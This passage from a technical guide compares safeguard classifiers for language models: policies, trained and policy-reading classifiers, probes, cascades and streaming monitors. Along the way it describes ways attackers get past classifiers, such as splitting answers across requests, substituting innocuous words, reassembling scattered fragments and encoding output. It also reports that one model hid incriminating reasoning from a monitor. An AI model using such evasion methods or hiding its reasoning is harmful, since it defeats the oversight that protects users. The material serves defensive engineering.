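Splitting the answer across eight requests is little trouble for the user. At 50 tokens a second, the full answer takes 80 seconds to generate either way, and the seven follow-up messages add perhaps a minute of typing, or almost nothing if a program sends them. A quota of 200 requests a day would still allow 25 such answers. The operator pays for more input, because each follow-up normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model. Over the eight requests, this adds 14,336 input tokens of the model's own earlier output.

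A length limit that splits harmful content across several responses gives the operator more chances to notice it. The model decides again at each request whether to continue, and a classifier can check each response separately. If the classifier had a 10% chance of flagging each piece, and the chances were independent, it would flag at least one of eight pieces 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57).

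Independence is a generous assumption. A classifier that misses the first piece because the text is in an unfamiliar language will probably miss the other seven for the same reason, and the chance stays close to 10%. Splitting can also make each piece look more harmless, since one step of a procedure, read alone, may resemble ordinary chemistry or programming. If a classifier would catch the complete answer half the time, it must catch each piece at least 8.3% of the time to do as well, again assuming independence. Splitting weakens a classifier less if it reads the earlier conversation along with the new response.

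A flag can also come after the user has already received several pieces. If each piece had a 10% chance of being flagged, and the operator blocked the flagged piece and ended the conversation there, the user would still receive about five of the eight pieces on average. A long, harmless answer split into eight pieces would also be checked eight times, with a chance of being flagged by mistake each time.

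It is unclear how often models comply when a user asks for the next piece of an answer. Beyer and colleagues cite signs that models become less robust over several turns, which would help an attacker, but they do not test splitting one answer across responses. Users can also resend the same request. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the attack success rate was 50%, as measured by their content-scoring judge. An output limit caps the length of each response but does not restrict how many a user can request.

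Very low limits are a partial exception. If an application only needs to return a category label, its builder can set a limit of ten tokens, and a 4,000-token answer would take 400 requests. A rate limit or usage alarm could catch that long before the answer was complete, although a single ten-token response could still contain an insult.

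## Choosing a classifier and what it reads

A length limit cuts harmful and harmless text alike. To tell them apart, an operator needs a classifier. The operator has to decide what counts as harmful, which kind of classifier to use, and how much of the conversation the classifier reads.

### The written policy

A classifier policy should list what is allowed as well as what is prohibited, because the difficult cases are close to the boundary between the two. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public summary of the company's method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Similarly, the hardware shop's chatbot should explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but not how to produce toxic gas from them on purpose.

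*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that summary, gives a fuller example for chemical weapons. The allowed list includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The prohibited list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Both lists are about chemistry, so a classifier that recognised only the subject would block everything on them. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting false positives, and they expanded it substantially when their prototype blocked too much harmless traffic.

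Some content is dual-use, meaning that the same information serves legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI argues that simply answering or refusing works poorly for these requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed, actionable one is not. A dual-use policy therefore has to specify more than the subject. The cybersecurity policy in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also considers who does the work, at what scale and against which target. It allows security education, debugging and the search for flaws in code when a human leads the work. It prohibits long-running automated searches for flaws and chained attacks on other people's live systems.

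The line between allowed and blocked responses can also depend on the user. OpenAI runs access programmes that let vetted security researchers and life-science organisations get some dual-use help that its monitors would otherwise block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use cybersecurity help for accounts the company considers higher risk. A classifier that reads only the text cannot apply either rule, so the operator's software has to look up the user's status and choose the matching policy.

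Many operators want to detect content that isn't dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Standard harm categories cover neither, so an operator should write the policy before comparing products. An operator can test a draft by having two people label the same fifty exchanges without conferring. Where they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and a classifier's labels will be unreliable there too.

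### From policy to trained classifier

The traditional way to build a classifier is to collect thousands of examples, label each one by hand and train a model on them. This is slow, and there are few real examples to collect for a subject like chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues instead generated their training examples from a written policy, which they call a constitution.

The classifier's training data comes from a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. This model reads the constitution and writes queries that cover the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model checks the results and removes accidental refusals, because any left among the harmful responses would teach the classifier to flag refusals.

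Next they use software to create variations of each example. The software translates the example, paraphrases it, varies the standing instructions that precede it, or rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each new version keeps the original's label because its meaning is the same. For example, a query written in five languages, with four paraphrases in each language and three jailbreak styles for each paraphrase, produces sixty examples.

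Attackers invent new styles, so Sharma and colleagues also prompt a helpful-only model with descriptions of jailbreak techniques and ask it to devise new attacks based on the queries it wrote earlier. Some of these attacks are very long, and some extend over several turns of conversation. To balance the hostile material, the researchers add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

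Finally, they fine-tune language models on the whole collection. For the classifier that reads prompts, they wrap the complete input in a template describing the task and train the model to output its classification as the next token. The classifier that reads responses produces a score after every token, so it can stop a response partway.

Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all generally raised recall at a fixed false positive rate. The method also makes a policy easier to change, because an operator can cover a new subject by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining, without more hand labelling. Sharma and colleagues did this when they moved from a broad policy on weapons of mass destruction to a narrower one on chemical weapons.

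The main weakness is that a model generates the examples, and real customers write differently. A later Anthropic paper suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. False positives also rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, as one would expect for a policy about chemicals. The method is hard to copy in full because application builders usually can't get access to a helpful-only model from a major developer. This matters less for a milder policy, such as one against fake product reviews, because an ordinary model will write the examples.

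### Five kinds of classifier

Few application builders will train a classifier from scratch. The table compares the usual options.

| Option | Cost of each check | What it takes to change the policy | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Almost nothing | Editing a list | Match wording, not meaning |
| Hosted moderation service | Low | The provider has to retrain | Categories chosen by the provider |
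| Open guard model | Moderate, on the operator's own hardware | Retraining, or a new prompt for models that read a policy | The operator has to run it |
| General model prompted with a policy | High | Editing the prompt | Slow |
| Linear probe | Almost nothing | Retraining | Needs access to the main model's internals |

Keyword rules are quick, and anyone can see why a rule fired. They work well for exact strings, such as the name of an unreleased product, but poorly for detecting harm. A list that includes "mustard gas" blocks a history essay and misses anyone who uses another name. Replacing sensitive words with innocuous ones can work even against a trained model. It was among the most successful strategies when Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in February 2025. Simple statistical filters have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues describe early filters that measured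 how improbable a prompt's text was. These could catch attacks that append gibberish, but they miss jailbreaks written in fluent English.

Hosted moderation services, such as OpenAI's, classify text by its meaning. OpenAI trained its classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled under a fixed policy. The classifier learned the boundary from these examples rather than from the policy's text. It can be accurate, fast and cheap, but a customer who disagrees with the boundary can only adjust the threshold for flagging text. The cloud platforms' filters are similar, although Bedrock lets customers add their own banned topics and words.

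An open guard model is a classifier that the operator downloads and runs. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are well-known examples. Customers' text stays on the operator's machines, and the classifier doesn't change until the operator replaces it, so test results stay valid longer. But the operator has to pay for the hardware and gets no automatic updates against new attacks.

#### Models that read the policy

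OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open guard model with a different design, taking both a policy and the text to judge as inputs. It reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict along with its reasoning. An operator can rewrite the policy and use the new version the same day. The model comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers how to word a policy and how long to make it.

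OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests the two models on applying several policies at once. A model scores a point only if it applies all of them correctly.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

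These all-or-nothing scores are a poor measure of accuracy on a single policy, because they can be low even when a model usually judges each policy correctly. Assuming there are six policies, a model that got each one right 88% of the time, independently, would get all six right only 46% of the time (0.88⁶ ≈ 0.46). On an older public test set, both model sizes had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on both public test sets, so an operator might reasonably try it first.

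General models can do the same job with a suitable prompt, and gpt-5-thinking came close to the specialised models here. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared their own method, training classifiers, with prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier in three ways: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. Their trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three, added fewer refusals on real traffic and used less computing power. The smaller model accounts for part of the reduction in computing power.

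OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion, even though it had a policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, to promote. It reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything. It recommends the policy-reading approach when a harm is new or still changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. An operator could start with a policy-reading model and train a small classifier once the policy has settled and there are enough labelled exchanges.

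OpenAI warns that these models' written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the operator's policy, so it is useful for debugging but is a poor record of why the model blocked something. The text under review may also contain planted instructions aimed at the classifier. In OpenAI's tests of such instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b kept to its original instructions 51.2% of the time, against 63.9% for the same model without the safeguard training. Those tests used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so they don't measure how often a planted instruction would change a verdict, but they do suggest that operators should check for this.

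#### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the main model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the thousands of internal numbers the model produces while it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has already done the heavy computation needed to interpret the text.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 paper, estimates that a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and that a separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

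On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Anthropic's models, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model about three times the size of the small one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody was adapting their approach to get past the probe.

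Only someone who runs the main model can use a probe, because API customers don't receive the model's activations. A probe also has to be trained for a specific model. OpenAI trains its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model because the activation patterns differ. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to retrain its probes just as often.

### Prompt, response or both

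A classifier may have to read both the prompt and the response to identify what information a user received. For example, a customer might list four cleaning products and ask a shop's chatbot which two give off toxic gas when mixed. If the chatbot replies, "The first and the third," the response looks harmless on its own, and the prompt is a sensible safety question that doesn't contain the answer.

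This exchange is innocent, but attackers exploit the same gap. Each arrangement has different strengths.

A prompt classifier can save the computation needed to generate a response, but it has to predict what the model will do. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the prompt instructs the model to reassemble a harmful request from fragments scattered through a long, otherwise ordinary text, such as a code file, so that no single passage looks wrong.

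A response classifier judges what the model wrote, however elaborate the prompt was. Sharma and colleagues credit theirs with mitigating many of the best-known jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with a long series of invented examples. But attackers can also get the model to disguise its response. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, they persuaded models to use innocuous names for sensitive chemicals, or to describe a process in metaphors that the prompt had defined. A response classifier can learn to recognise disguises that don't depend on the prompt, such as a standard text encoding, but a substitution invented for one conversation is much harder to recognise from the response alone.

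Sharma and colleagues had expected this problem and trained their prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up a code, so that each classifier covered a gap left by the other. This works as long as the prompt classifier recognises the set-up. An attacker who combines fragments in the prompt with a code in the response can get past both.

Writing in code does make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

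#### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the response as the model writes it, reading each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. If the model reassembles a scattered request, the pieces appear together in the response, and if the response uses a code, the classifier has also read the code's definition.

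The change needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as in the earlier system, although this comparison is based on only two weaknesses in the new system. Compute use rose by about 50%, because a larger model was now reading the responses.

Context can also prevent false positives. A threatening letter looks less alarming when it follows a request for a chapter of a thriller. This also gives attackers a reason to supply an innocent-sounding story. The story can't mislead a response classifier, which reads only the response. Cunningham and colleagues note that an operator could run both kinds of classifier together, although they chose the simpler design.

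An exchange classifier can track an answer split across several requests only if all those requests belong to one conversation. If the user starts a new conversation for each piece, the classifier receives a series of unrelated questions. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes the possibility that a user combines individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI runs separate automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. An application builder can do a simple version of this by counting flags per account, including scores close to the threshold.

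#### How much text fits

Every classifier has a maximum input length, and an exchange classifier reaches it sooner because its input includes the prompt, the earlier conversation and the response. A conversation that fits in the main model's context window may be too long for a small guard model. Published results may not cover such long conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with separate classifiers, and a coding assistant can exceed that length with a few files.

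A classifier's input limit differs between products and versions, so an operator should look it up for the exact version in use and check again after an upgrade. How the service handles text beyond the limit matters more than the limit itself. Returning an error is inconvenient but safe, provided the operator's software doesn't treat the error as a pass. If the service silently drops the end of the text, the classifier misses the newest part of the response. If it drops the beginning, the classifier loses the prompt and in effect checks only the response. The operator can split a long exchange into chunks and check each one, but this helps an attacker who scatters a request across a long document. To test which parts the classifier reads, the operator can place a sentence it reliably flags at the start, middle and end of a very long harmless text in turn.

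### Screening cheaply first

Running a good classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A cascade reduces the compute by having a classifier that needs little of it read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one.

The lightweight classifier escalates exchanges instead of blocking them, so its false positives use a little computing time but don't cause refusals. The operator can therefore set its threshold very low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, which meant escalating about 10% of all traffic. That rate would be unacceptable for a classifier that blocked exchanges.

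The first classifier's misses are more serious, because the better second classifier never receives the exchanges that the first fails to escalate. If the first classifier escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges (0.95 × 0.90). Improving the second classifier could never raise that figure above 95%.

#### What a cascade costs

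Call the cost of checking an exchange with the cheap classifier c₁, the cost with the better classifier c₂, and the share of traffic escalated e. Every exchange incurs c₁, and a share e also incurs c₂. Compared with running the better classifier on everything, the cost is:

(c₁ + e × c₂) / c₂ = c₁/c₂ + e

In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheaper classifier cost about a third as much as the better one and escalated about a tenth of the traffic to it. The cascade therefore cost 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times as much as running the better classifier on all traffic. The cheaper classifier accounted for 77% of that cost. Escalating less traffic could save at most the other 23%, so any larger saving required a cheaper first stage.

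A probe provides one, since it uses almost no compute. In the later system, a probe reads all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it, so the relative compute is 0 + 0.055 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. The table shows the compute used by all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, with the oldest set to 100.

| System | How it checks an exchange | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
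| Last generation | Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads everything | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Production system | Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 |

The drop from 27.8 to 3.5 is a factor of 7.9, as the formula predicts. The drop from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4, only part of which comes from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to a newer model for the larger classifier, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Rounding in the inputs may explain the gap, but an operator should expect a real cascade to save somewhat less than the formula suggests.

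The percentages compare the classifier systems' costs with each other, not with the cost of running the main model. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If Anthropic's last-generation system had a similar overhead, the production system would add less than 1% (3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%). This is a rough estimate because the two papers used different models.

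Savings also depend on the traffic. The 5.5% escalation rate is for Anthropic's customers as a whole. On a site that teaches chemistry, a probe for dangerous chemistry might escalate 60% of exchanges, and the second stage would cost about eleven times as much as it does at 5.5%. If the first stage costs a third as much per exchange as the second, the cascade stops saving money once it escalates two-thirds of exchanges. An operator with specialised traffic should measure the escalation rate on a sample before building anything.

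#### Combining the two scores

In Anthropic's production system, the separate classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. For each escalated exchange, the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, which expresses a probability p on a scale with no upper or lower limit: z = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of zero. Suppose the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm, a logit of 2.20, and the classifier estimates 30%, a logit of −0.85. The combined logit is 0.55 × 2.20 − 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%.

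The tiny probe gets more weight than the full language model because the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. When one misses an attack, the other has a fair chance of catching it. On the recorded attacks, the probe combined with a Haiku 4.5 classifier did substantially better than either alone, and better than two separate classifiers combined.

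The researchers chose the weights for that comparison using the same attacks on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. Equal weights did almost as well, so the exact weights probably matter little.

Very few escalated exchanges are blocked. During a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the production system flagged five (0.05%).

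### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, also uses a cascade for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, but its first stage, a fast classifier, checks only whether an exchange is about one of those subjects. If it is, a second model classifies the response using a detailed list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. OpenAI calls this second model a safety reasoner and describes it as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

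Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm, so it should ignore most ordinary biology questions, whereas OpenAI's filter is meant to escalate all of them. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack, and a new style of jailbreak may still be obviously about viruses. However, escalating by subject means the more compute-intensive model has to process many harmless questions, such as homework. People can also evade a topic filter by hiding the subject, as in a coded conversation.

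OpenAI has partly addressed that by adding classifiers that read the model's activations. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, use them alongside the older text-based topic filter, and either can trigger escalation on its own. The activation classifiers can also pause a response while another check runs. The smallest model, Luna, has only the text-based filter.

A reasoning model takes a lot of computing power to run as a second stage. In 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI tends to begin a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjust the policies as it learns more about the risks, which it can do without retraining the safety reasoner. Anthropic's design takes very little computing power to run, but changing a policy means generating new data and retraining both the probe and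 the classifier.

OpenAI measured the recall of its cascade on a deliberately difficult set of examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic.

| Recall | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures give a rough test of whether the prompt check and the response check catch different examples. If the two checks missed biology examples independently, both would miss 1.3% of them (0.123 × 0.103), and their combined recall would be 98.7%. For cybersecurity it would be 94.9%. The actual figures are lower, especially for cybersecurity, where adding the prompt check to the response check gained less than one percentage point. This comparison assumes that all three figures describe the same examples. If they do, most of the cybersecurity attacks that get past one check also get past the other,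 and having the same system check the same conversation again adds little.

These recall figures don't show whether OpenAI's design is better than Anthropic's. Recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and the companies tested on different examples with different definitions of harm. The choice depends more on what the operator can build. An application builder can put a topic filter before a policy-reading model by combining a hosted moderation service or a small trained classifier with gpt-oss-safeguard. Only operators who run the main model themselves can use a probe.

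GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, builds on the GPT-5.6 safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra's own biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same request. It also added a monitor that looks for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. The monitor covers every external use in which Astra can call tools, and OpenAI says this takes a significant amount of computing power.

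This monitor reads the model's chain of reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests that pushed the model to hide, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. An operator whose classifier reads reasoning should still retest it with each new model, because the new model's reasoning may be less informative.

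## Checking a response while it is being written

A classifier can score a response once, after the model has finished writing, or repeatedly while the model is writing. If the classifier scores only the finished response, the operator either makes the user wait for the check or shows the text immediately and retracts it if the score is high, by which time the user may have read it. Repeated checks allow the software to stop the response partway.

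### Delay and exposure

The delay depends on how fast the model writes. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model with 8 billion parameters took 22.7 seconds to write 1,024 tokens, or about 45 tokens a second. At that speed, if the response is held back until it is complete, the user waits about 11 seconds for 512 tokens and about a minute and a half for 4,096.

Holding back one batch at a time shortens the wait. If a batch has B tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and a check takes c seconds, the first text appears after this many seconds:

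B/v + c

If the model writes 45 tokens a second and each batch of 64 tokens takes an assumed 0.3 seconds to check, the user waits 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 seconds for the first text. The model keeps writing during each check, so the user then sees a steady stream, and the last words arrive 0.3 seconds after the model finishes. This works only if checking a batch takes less time than writing one. If each check took two seconds, the display would fall another 0.6 seconds behind with every batch, or about 37 seconds over 4,096 tokens.

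The table compares four arrangements for a 512-token response, using the same speeds.

| Arrangement | First text appears after | What the user can receive before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | 11.6 seconds | Nothing |
| Show it, retract if flagged | Almost at once | The whole response |
| Hold each 64-token batch until checked | 1.7 seconds | Earlier batches that passed |
| Check every 64 tokens without holding | Almost at once | Earlier text, plus up to 78 tokens of the flagged passage |

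The 78 tokens are one full batch plus the 14 that the model writes during the check. This total applies only if the classifier flags the first batch containing harmful text.

Retraction is reasonable against insults or graphic descriptions that a user didn't ask for, but nearly useless against someone who wants the content. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 45 words in 11 seconds, so a quick retraction spares an ordinary reader most of an offensive response. A user who wants the content can keep all of it by using a program that saves the stream. Retraction is the only option for a builder who streams responses and relies on OpenAI's moderation scores, because those scores arrive only with the full output.

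Fixed-size batches often end mid-sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the stream at sentence ends instead. It releases each sentence only after a guard model has checked it together with everything before it. The main model writes the next sentence during this check. A 20-word sentence is roughly 27 tokens and takes 0.6 seconds to write, so the user sees text slightly after the model writes it. A 512-token response needs about 19 checks, compared with 512 if the guard model ran after every token. Code and tables contain few full stops, so an operator who copies this design should also set a maximum batch size.

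A buffer cannot withdraw text after releasing it, so if an answer becomes recognisable as harmful only in its fifth batch, the user still has the first four.

### Why classifiers do worse on fragments

The easiest way to build a streaming check is to take a classifier trained on complete responses and run it on whatever the model has written so far. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference*. They trained four language models to classify complete responses, then ran each one after every token as if the response had ended there.

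| Classifier | Harmless responses flagged, complete text | Harmless responses flagged, fragments | Harmful responses caught, complete text | Harmful responses caught, fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

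Most of the drop in performance comes from false alarms. The largest model caught more harmful responses when it read fragments, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, fell from 92.75% to 78.60%. Its training may have gone badly, since it also did worse than the smaller models in the same family on complete text, but false alarms at least tripled for all four models.

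A streaming check can stop a harmless response by mistake because the classifier hasn't yet seen the context. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response about preventing overdoses, which a check may stop at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", before the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. Mistakes are also more likely because a harmless response read in fragments has to pass every check, rather than the single check applied to a complete response.

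A classifier that does well on complete responses therefore won't necessarily do well on responses still being written. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called StreamSafe, with labels for each sentence, and ran existing guard models on it. WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 95.4% on complete responses but flagged 45% of the safe ones partway through. LlamaGuard3-8B had an F1 of 91.8% and flagged 59%. GPT-5.5, which they used as a classifier without further training, did about as well as WildGuard on complete responses and flagged only 7% of safe ones partway through. But it caught 31% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 62% for WildGuard.

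These rates depend heavily on the material. On XSTest, another benchmark of sensitive but often harmless requests, WildGuard flagged only 5.7% of safe responses partway through. An operator who wants to stream should ask a vendor what share of harmless responses the classifier flags at any point, then measure that share on the application's own traffic.

### Training on partial responses

A classifier can learn to judge partial responses if its training data shows where the harm begins. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, taking extra samples around the first harmful sentence. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, and 15.2% on one of the benchmarks. Benchmarks contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, but even a small fraction of these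 false-positive rates would be too high for a system that blocks customers automatically.

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on labels for individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts and responses. Labelling every word by hand would have taken too long, so they asked a language model to label each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "the". Only about a third of the words in harmful responses were labelled harmful.

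During training, the monitor has two outputs. One scores each token, and the other scores the complete response from its last token. An extra penalty ties the two together. If c_response is the score for the whole response and c_token is the highest score of any token in it, training tries to maximise this quantity:

1 − c_response + c_response × c_token

The result is low only when the monitor gives the whole response a high harm score but gives every token a low one. With a response score of 0.9 and a highest token score of 0.1, the result is 0.19. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the result is 0.91. Penalizing low results therefore trains the token scorer to give at least one token a high score whenever the whole response is harmful. After training, the researchers remove the response scorer, and only the token scorer runs while the main model writes.

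The monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, a number the operator chooses. In the researchers' tests, raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

The largest version reached a macro F1 of 97.45%. It flagged 2.3% of harmless responses, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary classifier of the same size when it was given fragments. On average, it read only the first 18% of a harmful response before stopping it. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which the user would already have if the software released text immediately. Up to a fifth of harmful responses got past the 30% mark, or about 125 words. The monitor has to read harmless responses to the end.

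These results come from a held-out part of FineHarm, labelled by the same method as the rest, and not from people trying to evade the monitor. Li, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by parts of speech can miss subtler kinds of harm. Li, Wu and colleagues tried to compare the monitor with their own system but could not fully reproduce it because its paper describes one component too briefly.

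### Kelp and FreoStream

Li, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba published Kelp in October 2025. Like a linear probe, it reads the main model's internal activations, but it also keeps a running memory of the evidence. It has 20 million parameters and adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token, or 1.9% of generation time.

Kelp learns from labels for complete responses and needs no labels for individual words. Its training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, it discourages sudden jumps in the harm score and any fall once the score has risen. Openings are usually harmless, as the training assumes. The researchers found the first harmful word among the first ten words in only 1.25% of cases.

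This training method accounted for most of the improvement in streaming. On responses to the WildGuard prompts, Kelp's architecture with ordinary training had an F1 of 0.84 when the researchers used only its final score, but 0.51 when any flagged token stopped the response. With the new training, the F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.83. In the same streaming test on S-Eval, a set of jailbreak prompts, the F1 was 0.92. Replacing flagged responses with a refusal reduced the share of harmful responses on WildGuard from 16.5% to 2.0%.

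Kelp has to be trained for the particular model it monitors. It transferred well between two Qwen models of different sizes, but a version trained on Llama's responses did notably worse on Qwen, especially in streaming. LlamaGuard3, a much larger guard model, scored an F1 of 0.89 on the WildGuard streaming test after training on the same data, beating Kelp. Like any probe, Kelp is available only to operators who run the main model themselves.

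FreoStream, from June 2026, works on text and is designed to reduce false alarms by adding a second check. A small streaming classifier checks every token. When it flags one, a second component predicts how the response will continue and reasons about whether the whole is safe. The software stops the response only if the second component also classifies it as unsafe. In the overdose example, the second component might predict that advice on prevention will follow and let the response continue.

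Wang, Shen and colleagues also retrained the first classifier to better recognise disguised attacks. The table shows what each change did when GPT-4o wrote the responses. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but harmless requests that ended in a refusal.

| System | Over-refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original streaming classifier (Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B) | 28.37% | 17.18% |
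| Retrained classifier only | 28.71% | 12.03% |
| Second opinion only | 7.11% | 17.10% |
| FreoStream, with both | 7.20% | 12.51% |

Retraining the first classifier accounts for the whole drop in successful attacks. The drop in over-refusals comes entirely from adding a second component that can overrule the first classifier's flags. This component can't raise flags itself, so it can't catch anything the first classifier misses, and adding it to the retrained classifier let slightly more attacks through.

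Some attacks remain difficult to recognise before the response is complete. An attack that disguises words in both the prompt and the response succeeded in 27% of attempts against FreoStream, compared with 15% against a guard model that read the finished response and reasoned about it. Wang, Shen and colleagues also note that the second check depends on how well it predicts the missing text, adds some delay and makes the system harder to schedule, and that they tested it on benchmarks instead of real conversations. The model continues to write during the second check, so an operator has to decide whether to hold back the new text until the check finishes.

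### Training a streaming probe

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also had labels only for complete exchanges, and they dealt with the problem in the mathematics of training. At token t, their linear probe scores the main model's activations, ψ_t, using learned weights W and a constant b:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns this logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

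A single odd token can produce a very high logit, so the probe averages the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +10. Without averaging, that one token would give a probability above 99.99%. The average logit of about −3.1 gives a probability of about 4%. Averaging also makes the probe react more slowly to real harm, since about half the window, or eight tokens, has to look harmful before the average rises above zero. At 45 tokens a second, that takes less than 0.2 seconds. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

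#### Two responses with the same opening

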